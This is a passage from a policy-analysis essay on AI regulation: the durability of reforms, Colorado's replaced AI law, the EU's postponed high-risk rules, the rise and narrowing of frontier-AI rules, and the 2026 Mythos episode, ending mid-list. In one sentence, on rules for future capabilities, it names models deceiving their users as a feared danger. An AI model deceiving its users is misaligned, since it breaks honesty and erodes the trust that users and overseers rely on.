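All twelve episodes in the table ended in a formal act, which makes them a poor sample for finding causes. Suppose ten of the twelve reversals followed a vivid event and two did not. If there were 100 controversies with a vivid event and 100 without, the chance of a reversal would be 10% in the first group and 2% in the second, so vivid events would appear to matter a lot. But if there were 500 controversies with a vivid event and 100 without, the chance would be 2% in both groups, and vivid events would make no difference. The twelve reversals are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell which conclusion is right without counting the controversies that did not end in a reversal.

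Much of the writing on AI policy looks only at cases where policy changed. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that high-profile incidents have played a key role in AI policy. They cite the pushback against algorithms used in selecting UK visa applicants, an act on the use of AI in job interviews, and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. Policy changed in all three cases. König and Wenzelburger's study of pretrial tools also looks only at states that pulled back. Schiff's study of federal AI documents did not select for such cases, and it found that few of the documents mentioned a scandal.

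The Apple Card set off a controversy that later faded. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card's algorithm had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said he and his wife had a similar experience. The story spread around the world, and within days New York's financial regulator announced an investigation into Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer.

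The complaint had a simple example, a famous company and a well-known insider on the critics' side. But the regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and reported in March 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination. It criticised the bank's customer service and explained that spouses who share their money can still have very different credit histories. Lenders continued to use algorithms to set credit limits.

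Evidence may have prevented a reversal in this case, which a list of reversals would leave out. The delay may have mattered just as much. The regulator reported after sixteen months, when few people were still paying attention, so opinion might not have reversed even if the regulator had found something wrong.

Other systems stayed in use despite lasting controversy. In July 2016, two months after ProPublica's article, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could keep considering COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided they received written warnings about the tool's limits. South Wales Police lost a court case over live facial recognition in 2020 but went on using it under new rules. Officials can therefore respond to a judgment against a system by fixing it and continuing to use it.

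A better test would list incidents before their outcomes were known and follow each for several years. Researchers could compare equally vivid events, such as two crashes with similar injuries, and look for what differed when only one led to a suspension. Until someone does this, the table supports a claim about how quickly action followed in the controversies that led to it, but provides little evidence of how often scandals lead to action.

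## What makes a change of policy last?

Some of the formal acts that ended those twelve episodes lasted much longer than others. Durability is how far a policy survives, in text and in practice, after attention has fallen. A rule can stay on the books without being enforced, or be enforced without changing the behaviour it targets. The table therefore covers the rule's text, its enforcement and its effect on behaviour separately, for nine measures from the earlier cases.

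| Measure | Still in force? | Enforced? | Has the practice stayed changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England drops its A-level model, 2020 | Yes | Government ran the system itself | Yes |
| Australia stops raising debts on averaged income alone, 2019 | Yes | Government ran the system itself | Yes |
| California suspends Cruise, 2023 | Until Cruise closed its robotaxi service | Yes | Cruise never returned, but Waymo expanded |
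| San Francisco bans facial recognition, 2019 | Yes | Partly | Partly; officers asked other forces to search |
| New Orleans bans facial recognition, 2020 | No, replaced after 19 months | Few ways to check | No |
| Court rules against South Wales Police, 2020 | Yes | Police rewrote their rules | No, live scanning continued |
| EU rules on ranked feeds, 2023 | Yes | First fine was not for ranking | Unclear |
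| Australia's age limit for social media, 2025 | Yes | Yes, Meta removed 1.5 million accounts | Mostly not, after three months |
| Meta's fact-checking in the US, 2016 | No, ended after eight years | Company policed itself | No |

Changes in practice lasted most clearly in England and Australia, where the government gave up its own system and only had to refrain from restarting it. A rule that restricts others needs inspectors, and the people it restricts have time to look for ways around it. Nine measures are too few to prove this, but they suggest that counting unrepealed laws would overstate how much practice has changed.

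### Why reforms unravel after they pass

The political scientist Eric Patashnik examined six American reforms in *Reforms at Risk* (2008). He told the Niskanen Center that "the political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted". According to Kelman's (2008) review, Patashnik chose reforms that served the general public, lacked powerful backers and often hurt powerful interests. Such reforms are vulnerable because the many people who gain stop paying attention, while the few who lose keep watching. Timing makes this worse. Drawing on her experience of running the Clinton administration's programme to overhaul government, Kamarck argues in *Reinventing Reform* that reform is almost always unpopular at first, and that the officials who introduced it have often left office by the time it produces results.

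Two of Patashnik's cases turned out very differently. In 1978 Congress let airlines choose their own routes and fares, and it later closed the agency that had controlled them. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, so going back would have been expensive for the industry, and no agency remained to run the old system. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut tax rates and paid for the cut by closing tax breaks. But the committees that had written the old tax breaks kept the power to write new ones, and used it over the following years. In Kelman's summary, reforms last best when they change institutions or the way government makes policy.

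Policy feedback occurs when a law changes the politics around it, for example by creating groups and agencies that will defend it. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is the standard example. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, President Lyndon Johnson was confident that older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits, and the programme has been a great political success. But some of its sponsors had hoped it would lead to coverage for other groups, and it did not.

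Feedback can also weaken a law by giving its opponents a reason to organise. Patashnik's later book, *Countermobilization* (2023), is about this kind of backlash. A law can also lose its effect without being amended, when circumstances change and legislators do not update it. Galvin and Hacker study this process, known as policy drift. It could happen to Virginia's requirement that police facial recognition score at least 98% in federal tests, which would no longer exclude anything once every product on the market passed.

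Rules on algorithms tend to create few defenders. If a ban saves someone from being wrongly arrested after a false match, she never finds out, but the police department knows which searches it could not run. Legislators can partly make up for this by creating jobs that depend on the rule, such as auditor, inspector or permit officer. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has regulated driverless cars through several swings in opinion, and its staff do this work whether or not the cars are in the news. Mandatory reports also help by giving critics fresh evidence, but they are not enough. The quarterly reports in New Orleans, for example, did not cover the live alerts that some officers received.

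### How quickly each instrument can be made and undone

| Instrument | Time to make | Who can undo it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Days; IBM took 14 after George Floyd's murder | The company, at any time |
| Executive order | Days to months; needs one signature | The next president or governor, on the first day in office |
| Permit decision | Weeks; 22 days for Cruise | The agency, once satisfied; about a year for Pony.ai |
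| City ordinance | Weeks to months; about one month in New Orleans | A new council majority, or the state legislature |
| Statute | Weeks to many years | A later legislature, usually with the governor's or president's agreement |
| Court ruling | Usually years | A higher court or, in many cases, a new statute |

Policies that one person or agency can make alone are quick to adopt and quick to undo. A statute usually takes longer to pass, but a repeal must then get past the same committees, chambers and vetoes. This protection is strong in Congress, which has been trying without success to pass a law on self-driving cars since 2017. It is much weaker in a state where one party controls both chambers and the governorship. Colorado's AI law took 37 days from introduction to signature in 2024, and the bill that repealed it took 13 days in 2026.

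A court ruling is hard to reverse but often easy to satisfy, as it was for South Wales Police.

A president also cannot repeal a state law by executive order. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Donald Trump's order of 11 December 2025 tried to curb state AI laws indirectly. The order directed the attorney general to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal infrastructure money from states that did not comply.

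### What legislators agreed on before 2022

Broad support might protect a law, since a change of government would then matter less. The best evidence on early support for AI laws comes from Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, and 129 from 44 states responded.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
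|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of self-driving vehicles outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% |

Of the legislators surveyed, 65% wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties. So the two parties agreed that there was a problem but disagreed about how firmly government should deal with it. These results could be well off, because the response rate was about 2% and those who answered may care more about AI than their colleagues do.

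Jacobson and colleagues also studied four AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022, and identified four things that can set the parties against each other:

- **How legislators define the problem.** Idaho's 2019 bill on pretrial risk scores would at first have required proof that the tools were free of bias. Members disputed that any bias existed, so the sponsor dropped the requirement and kept only public access to the tools' workings. The bill then passed unanimously.
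- **Which policy tool they choose.** In 2019 Illinois required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to obtain their consent. Both parties supported this. Two years later, an amendment made some employers report applicants' race to the state, and a small group of Republicans voted against it.
- **Who takes part.** When Colorado debated the use of algorithms in insurance in 2021, ten insurance associations opposed the bill, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote.
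- **Which existing policy area the issue joins.** Colorado's 2022 bill on facial recognition covered schools as well as police, which kept it from becoming another argument about crime. Six academics supported it, and so did some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill.

Sponsors can influence all four. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for attaching a new issue to the policy area with the friendliest politics. Jeffrey Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, who helped draft the Idaho bill, was one of the most successful at this. He told a Republican-controlled committee that transparency mattered whether or not anyone could solve racial bias. The next year, before California's referendum, he argued that bias made risk scores indefensible.

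### Does early agreement predict durability?

Jacobson and colleagues suspect that much of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted a weak law as a first step towards a stronger one, and Republicans may have accepted it because they gave up little and it implied approval of the technology. Both would vote yes but disagree as soon as someone proposed the second step, as happened in Illinois. The study ends in 2022 and covers only bills that passed, so it explains how agreement breaks down better than it predicts which laws survive.

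In the earlier cases, a lopsided vote did not reliably predict whether a policy would last. The SELF DRIVE Act and the Kids Online Safety Act each passed one chamber with little opposition, but neither got through the other in the same Congress. New Orleans undid its facial recognition ban, although only one council member had voted against the ban. A large majority is the best evidence that a law will last when the law places a significant burden on someone, because its supporters have then already faced organised opposition. Notice and consent rules may last because nobody thinks they are worth repealing.

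By 2025, wealthier, younger and more Democratic states had introduced the most AI legislation, according to Denford and colleagues' study of 385 state bills. The study counts bills introduced, so it doesn't show whether Democratic states keep the laws they pass.

### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Their developers must, among other things, manage risks and control quality. These duties were due to apply to most such systems from 2 August 2026.

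In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators for the Parliament and national governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026) described the deal as weakening the rules for industry as well as delaying them. The governments gave final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

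Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The deadline is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. If a hiring program rejects someone in early 2027, that person will therefore not have the protection that the 2024 text would have provided by then.

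Other parts of the Act went ahead. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records that the Act's general starting date did not move, and the amendment added a ban on apps that create sexualised deepfakes. The National Law Review warned companies not to treat the change as a broad pause.

### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado passed the broadest state AI law in the country in May 2024. It would have required companies to assess and disclose their use of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and to act to prevent discrimination. All nine sponsors were Democrats, and the House vote was 41–22, according to LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed it with reservations and asked legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect in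 February 2026, the Workforce Bulletin reported.

Legislators failed to agree on changes to the law in their regular 2025 session, so Polis put it on the agenda of a special session that August. Sponsors thought they had a deal on a Sunday night, but it had collapsed by Monday because business and technology leaders opposed it, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. The legislature then just delayed the law's start to 30 June 2026, in a bill still called "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems" (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004*, 2025). The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the House passed the bill 48–14 and that Democrats cast all but two of the votes against it. Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the bill before it was reduced to a delay, said that big technology companies "don't want to be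 responsible".

In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's AI bias law. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law was unconstitutional because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado's attorney general joined the other parties in asking the court to suspend its deadlines because legislators might soon change the law, and a judge temporarily shielded companies from penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*.

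Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the 2024 law never applied to anyone. The Senate had passed the replacement 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The new law covers many of the same decisions but drops the broad duty to prevent discrimination, leaving discrimination to existing law. Companies must tell people when they use an automated system in a decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, they have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played, and the person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human review the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

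As of 20 November 2026, the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The attorney general was still finishing the detailed rules in October, when he said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or else a grace period or staged dates. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

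In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal to limit state AI laws still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though the ban had been repealed.

### Correction or a reward for lobbying?

Supporters say both changes made the laws workable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the amendment as helping companies while keeping the Act's main provisions, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says it addresses acknowledged problems with implementation. One was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to show compliance. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that Colorado turned its attention from the technology to its effects on people. Robert Rodriguez,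 the chief sponsor of both Colorado laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

Critics reply that companies lobbied, when few people were watching, and won what they could not get when the laws passed. Patashnik describes this pattern, and Colorado's failed compromise of August 2025 fits it well. Polis's reservations fit it less well, because he stated them on the day he signed the law. Critics in Europe also disagreed with one another. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) found that industry thought the EU's wider deregulation was too slow and digital rights groups thought it went too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the AI Act too demanding, called the changes "more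 cosmetic than real" and said Brussels had only bought time.

The European delay is more plausibly a correction than Colorado's change, because it addressed a specific problem, set fixed dates and kept most of the high-risk duties in the text. Colorado removed the central duty of its law before anyone could see whether it worked. That was a retreat from the law's original aim, though it may still have been wise, since a narrower law that takes effect protects people more than a broad one that never does.

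Repeated delay also discourages companies from preparing. A lender that spent money to comply with Colorado's law by February 2026 ended up worse off than a competitor that waited. If enough companies decide to wait next time, they will be able to tell legislators truthfully before the next deadline that industry is not ready.

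## What became of the first opening for frontier AI rules?

People who wanted rules for frontier AI after November 2022 were mostly trying to prevent disasters that had not happened, whereas Colorado's legislators were regulating software that companies already used to hire and lend. Within a year, advocates of frontier rules had a presidential order, an international declaration and the first government testing institutes. By February 2025, a new president had revoked the order, and his vice president was dismissing talk of safety as hand-wringing. Yet the first American statutes on frontier AI passed later that year.

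### How extreme risk became a subject for governments

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The launch drew attention as suddenly as a disaster would have, though it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense because it hurt nobody. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found a massive increase in news coverage, including in outlets that had rarely written about AI. Journalists also wrote more about the dangers of AI and less about AI as a solution to other problems.

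The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading lab paused. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) lists 19 of the most powerful executives and investors in AI, 18 of whom did not sign.

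Company leaders were more willing to ask for regulation than to stop work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 16 May that government intervention would be "critical" (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). He suggested licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He also wanted companies to test such models before release, with outside help, and publish the results.

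Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the other signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists. This is how a cascade makes speaking out less risky. A legislator who talked about extinction in 2022 risked looking eccentric, but by June 2023 she could cite the people building the technology.

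### The order, the summit and the institutes

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results (Federal Register, 2023). Until officials set a new definition, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of data centres that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full capacity, such a centre would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

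No existing model was that large, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. The duty therefore put little burden on companies at first, and it did not let officials block a release.

Two days later, 28 countries, including China and the United States, met with the European Union at Bletchley Park in England. Their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. According to *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), a smaller group, without China, discussed safety testing with ten companies.

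Britain turned its AI taskforce into the world's first AI Safety Institute, and the United States founded its own. The institutes tested models that companies agreed to share, but they had no power to order changes. At the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

### California's veto

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt to turn such promises into American law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the attorney general and be able to shut down models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. The state assembly passed the bill 41–9 in August 2024.

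OpenAI opposed the bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that Altman had called regulation essential only fifteen months earlier. The company argued that the federal government should set such rules, which was consistent with his request for federal licensing. Anthropic first opposed the bill and then, after amendments, wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Eight Democratic members of Congress told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that they feared for California's "innovation economy".

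Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of large ones. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. But he agreed with the bill's sponsor that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he commissioned an expert report on what to do instead.

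### Washington and Paris in early 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Trump's replacement order, published in the Federal Register (2025), made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything done under the old order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with that policy.

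Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *Read*, a transcript of the speech. The hosts had already renamed the event the AI Action Summit. Its closing declaration called for AI to be inclusive, safe and sustainable, among other things, and 61 countries signed it, including China, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The United States and Britain, which had started the series of summits fifteen months before, refused to sign. Business groups welcomed Vance's speech, which Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called "a much-needed paradigm shift".

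Some of the earlier work survived under other names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which kept its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, several state legislators wrote bills with high computing thresholds inspired by Biden's order.

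### How far did the language change?

In 2023 Altman had asked Congress to require testing before release. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that when he returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous". When senators asked whether a federal agency should set standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." His stated position had reversed, and the argument that regulation belonged in Washington could no longer explain the change, because he now doubted the need for federal standards too.

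The two hearings are a less reliable guide to what senators thought, because different committees held them on different subjects. A judiciary subcommittee held the first to discuss oversight of AI. The commerce committee held the second, titled "Winning the AI Race", on a subject set by its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, also talked about winning against China, but she still wanted federal standards and regretted that bills on them had stalled the year before.

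To look for a wider pattern, Pérez-Urbina compared two texts by each of seven executives and investors, published between 2017 and 2025. He coded every sentence for trust in technology as the answer to social problems, or for doubts about it. Five of the seven became more pro-technology. Sundar Pichai of Google, for example, moved from a balanced 2020 article on why AI needed regulation to a one-sided 2025 article about a "golden age of innovation". Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in 2024, moved the other way.

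Two texts per person are weak evidence of a trend, as Pérez-Urbina acknowledges, because people write differently for different audiences. Anthropic's Dario Amodei scored as strongly critical in 2023, when he wrote about his company's safety policy, and less critical in 2024, when he wrote about what AI could do for the world. The choice of subject could account for much of that difference.

Companies also adopted the government's language when they wrote to it. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Google told the White House that policy would decide a "global AI competition", and Anthropic supported the aim of strengthening American "dominance", though it also asked for more government awareness of powerful systems. Companies kept using the word "safety", but it had come to mean a company procedure more than a reason for new laws. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026)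 found that the word remained central to OpenAI's own publications in mid-2025, mostly in phrases such as "safety testing".

### The laws that came after the turn

In Europe, the opening of 2023 produced rules that took effect after the Paris summit. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models during negotiations. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, must also assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how to comply. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. It had dropped a separate plan for AI liability in February 2025.

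Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their main tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who had co-sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, led the effort. She had abandoned a compromise with Ted Cruz because she feared that even a weaker moratorium would block state laws protecting children. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters, including Cruz, also voted to remove it. The margin was therefore larger than the actual support for state AI regulation, but the vote showed that the industry's allies in Congress could not yet pass a federal override of state laws, known as preemption.

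Newsom signed California's SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener sponsored both bills, and SB 53 followed the expert report Newsom had commissioned. New York's legislature had passed its RAISE Act in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. Both laws were less strict than SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025) |
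|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers, computing providers, auditors | Developers | Developers |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Required | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
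| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |

CSIS concludes that the strictest bills failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July but removed it before the final vote. The new laws still went further than the promises made in Seoul, because a company that broke its published framework could now be fined.

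Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump issued his December 2025 order against state AI laws.

### What narrowed the opening?

The change of government explains the end of Biden's order. Trump's party had promised in July 2024 to repeal it, and no Democratic president would have had much reason to. The change does not explain the failure of SB 1047, which a Democratic governor vetoed five weeks before the election with encouragement from Democrats in Congress. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, urged more investment in AI to stay ahead of China in a speech that October. The AI Now Institute treats the speech as an early sign of the turn.

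Lobbying explains what the laws contain better than it explains when opinion turned. Companies and business groups fought SB 1047, and the laws that followed it leave out the provisions they most disliked. But they were just as able to lobby in 2023, when several of their leaders were asking for rules. Large technology companies also lobbied for the moratorium and lost.

Fear of China gave opponents of AI regulation their best argument, but it probably did not start the shift in opinion. China was already a rival in 2023, when Britain invited it to the Bletchley summit. The Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American politicians and investors with its R1 model, but released it on the same day that Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Schiff found that federal AI documents were already stressing innovation and international rivalry between 2016 and 2020. By that standard, 2023 was the exception,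 and officials then returned to their usual way of talking about AI.

They could do so easily because there had been no disaster. Supporters of a rule on driverless cars could point to Elaine Herzberg or the woman under the Cruise car, but supporters of SB 1047 could cite only forecasts. The lack of a disaster was probably the main reason strict rules were vulnerable, because legislators had to weigh a definite cost against a disputed risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act still passed without a disaster, after their sponsors reduced the cost.

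### Rules for capabilities that do not yet exist

Some people who take extreme risks seriously think advocates asked for too much too soon. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argues that the policy window opened before models could do most of what the rules were meant to prevent, such as helping with large cyberattacks or deceiving their users. A rule against a future danger imposes paperwork at once, while its benefits arrive later and nobody notices them. To win support for it, advocates have to describe the danger vividly, and they lose credibility if the danger is slow to appear.

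Leicht's example is biological weapons. Policy organisations usually hedged their warnings, but some decision-makers concluded that the danger was more urgent than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that current models added little risk, the advocates' reputation suffered. The fight over SB 1047 also brought together opponents who would organise faster next time. Leicht would have used the first opening to build, fund and protect the testing institutes, whose advice would carry weight when the dangers became concrete.

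Events since then only partly support him. The American institute did survive a hostile change of government. But the organised opposition he expected did not stop SB 53. The veto of the more ambitious SB 1047 led directly to the report that prepared the way for SB 53, and may have made the later bill look reasonable by comparison.

Waiting for the first clear sign of a dangerous capability is safe only if the time between that sign and serious harm is longer than the time a government needs to bring a rule into force. In California, SB 53 took effect almost 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began 32 months after ChatGPT's release. If legislators had started work only at the first clear sign, and serious harm had followed within a year, both sets of rules would have come too late. Leicht accepts that his argument is weaker if dangerous capabilities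 arrive suddenly, without warning.

An agency that already has powers can make *L* much shorter, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did with Cruise. This supports Leicht's emphasis on institutions, but the AI institutes had no such powers. Giving them any would have required the kind of contested law he wanted to postpone.

Thresholds partly answer these objections. A rule that applies only to models larger than any yet built imposes no costs until someone builds one, which addresses Leicht's objection about early costs. Newsom's objection remains, because size is an imperfect sign of danger. Altman's original proposal, a threshold based on capabilities, would match the danger better, but regulators would need reliable tests of what a model can do.

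### Did the early alarm serve the companies?

Other critics thought the alarm of 2023 was aimed at the wrong problem. TechTarget reported that some responded to the extinction statement by saying existing harms, such as biased algorithms, should come first. Vice President Kamala Harris made a similar point in London during the Bletchley summit, calling for action on threats that were already hurting people as well as on existential ones. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of extinction distracted from enforcing existing laws and brought governments closer to the industry. Most of the resulting safety work was voluntary, and companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI helped the AI safety institutes develop their tests. Opponents of licensing argued that it would protect large companies from rivals that couldn't afford to comply.

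Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, replied in 2023 that governments should deal with both kinds of harm and few people had worried about pandemics before Covid-19. The record on present harms also gives the critics' argument limited support. Colorado passed its law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, at the height of the debate over extreme risk, and business opposition did far more to weaken it than any competition for attention did.

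The charge that regulation served incumbents fits the voluntary commitments and the licensing proposal better than SB 1047. That bill covered only the most expensive models, so it would have left most small rivals alone while burdening OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all opposed it. Companies may well have welcomed rules they could help write and resisted rules that exposed them to lawsuits. But even if they acted out of self-interest in 2023, that would not show that the warnings were false. In April 2026, sixteen months after Leicht listed large-scale cyberattacks among the dangers still to come, Anthropic restricted the release of a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

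## What moved opinion on frontier AI in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model. Within two months President Trump, who had spent his first year back in office removing AI rules, was asking companies to show their strongest models to the government before release. A second shift began in September, when an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned. Senators then discussed letting the government block unsafe models, but Trump refused to go that far. By early December neither shift had produced a federal law.

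### How Mythos reached the White House

Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected companies, including Apple, Google and the security firm CrowdStrike, because criminals could have used it to break into computer systems. On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting about the danger, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, and the White House then took a far more conciliatory tone towards the company, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*

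The release of Mythos brought powerful people into the debate who had played little part in earlier arguments about AI safety, although, like the launch of ChatGPT, it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was not usually involved in AI policy but listened to Bessent's concerns about the financial sector. The framing had also changed, so a Republican official could treat a model that finds software flaws as a threat to banks without accepting any of the 2023 campaigners' claims about extinction.

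Officials still argued over who should respond. Bessent thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026).

### The order Trump rejected, then signed

The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order on 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would turn into a licence. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026), worried that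 it could shrink America's lead over China.

Some of Trump's supporters disagreed with Sacks. Days earlier, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 allies had urged the president to make testing compulsory. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a split between the billionaires and much of Trump's base.

Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June that was mostly the same as the draft. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed version allowed 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

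Much of the order concerns the government's own computer defences. The part on frontier models, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
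2. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies.
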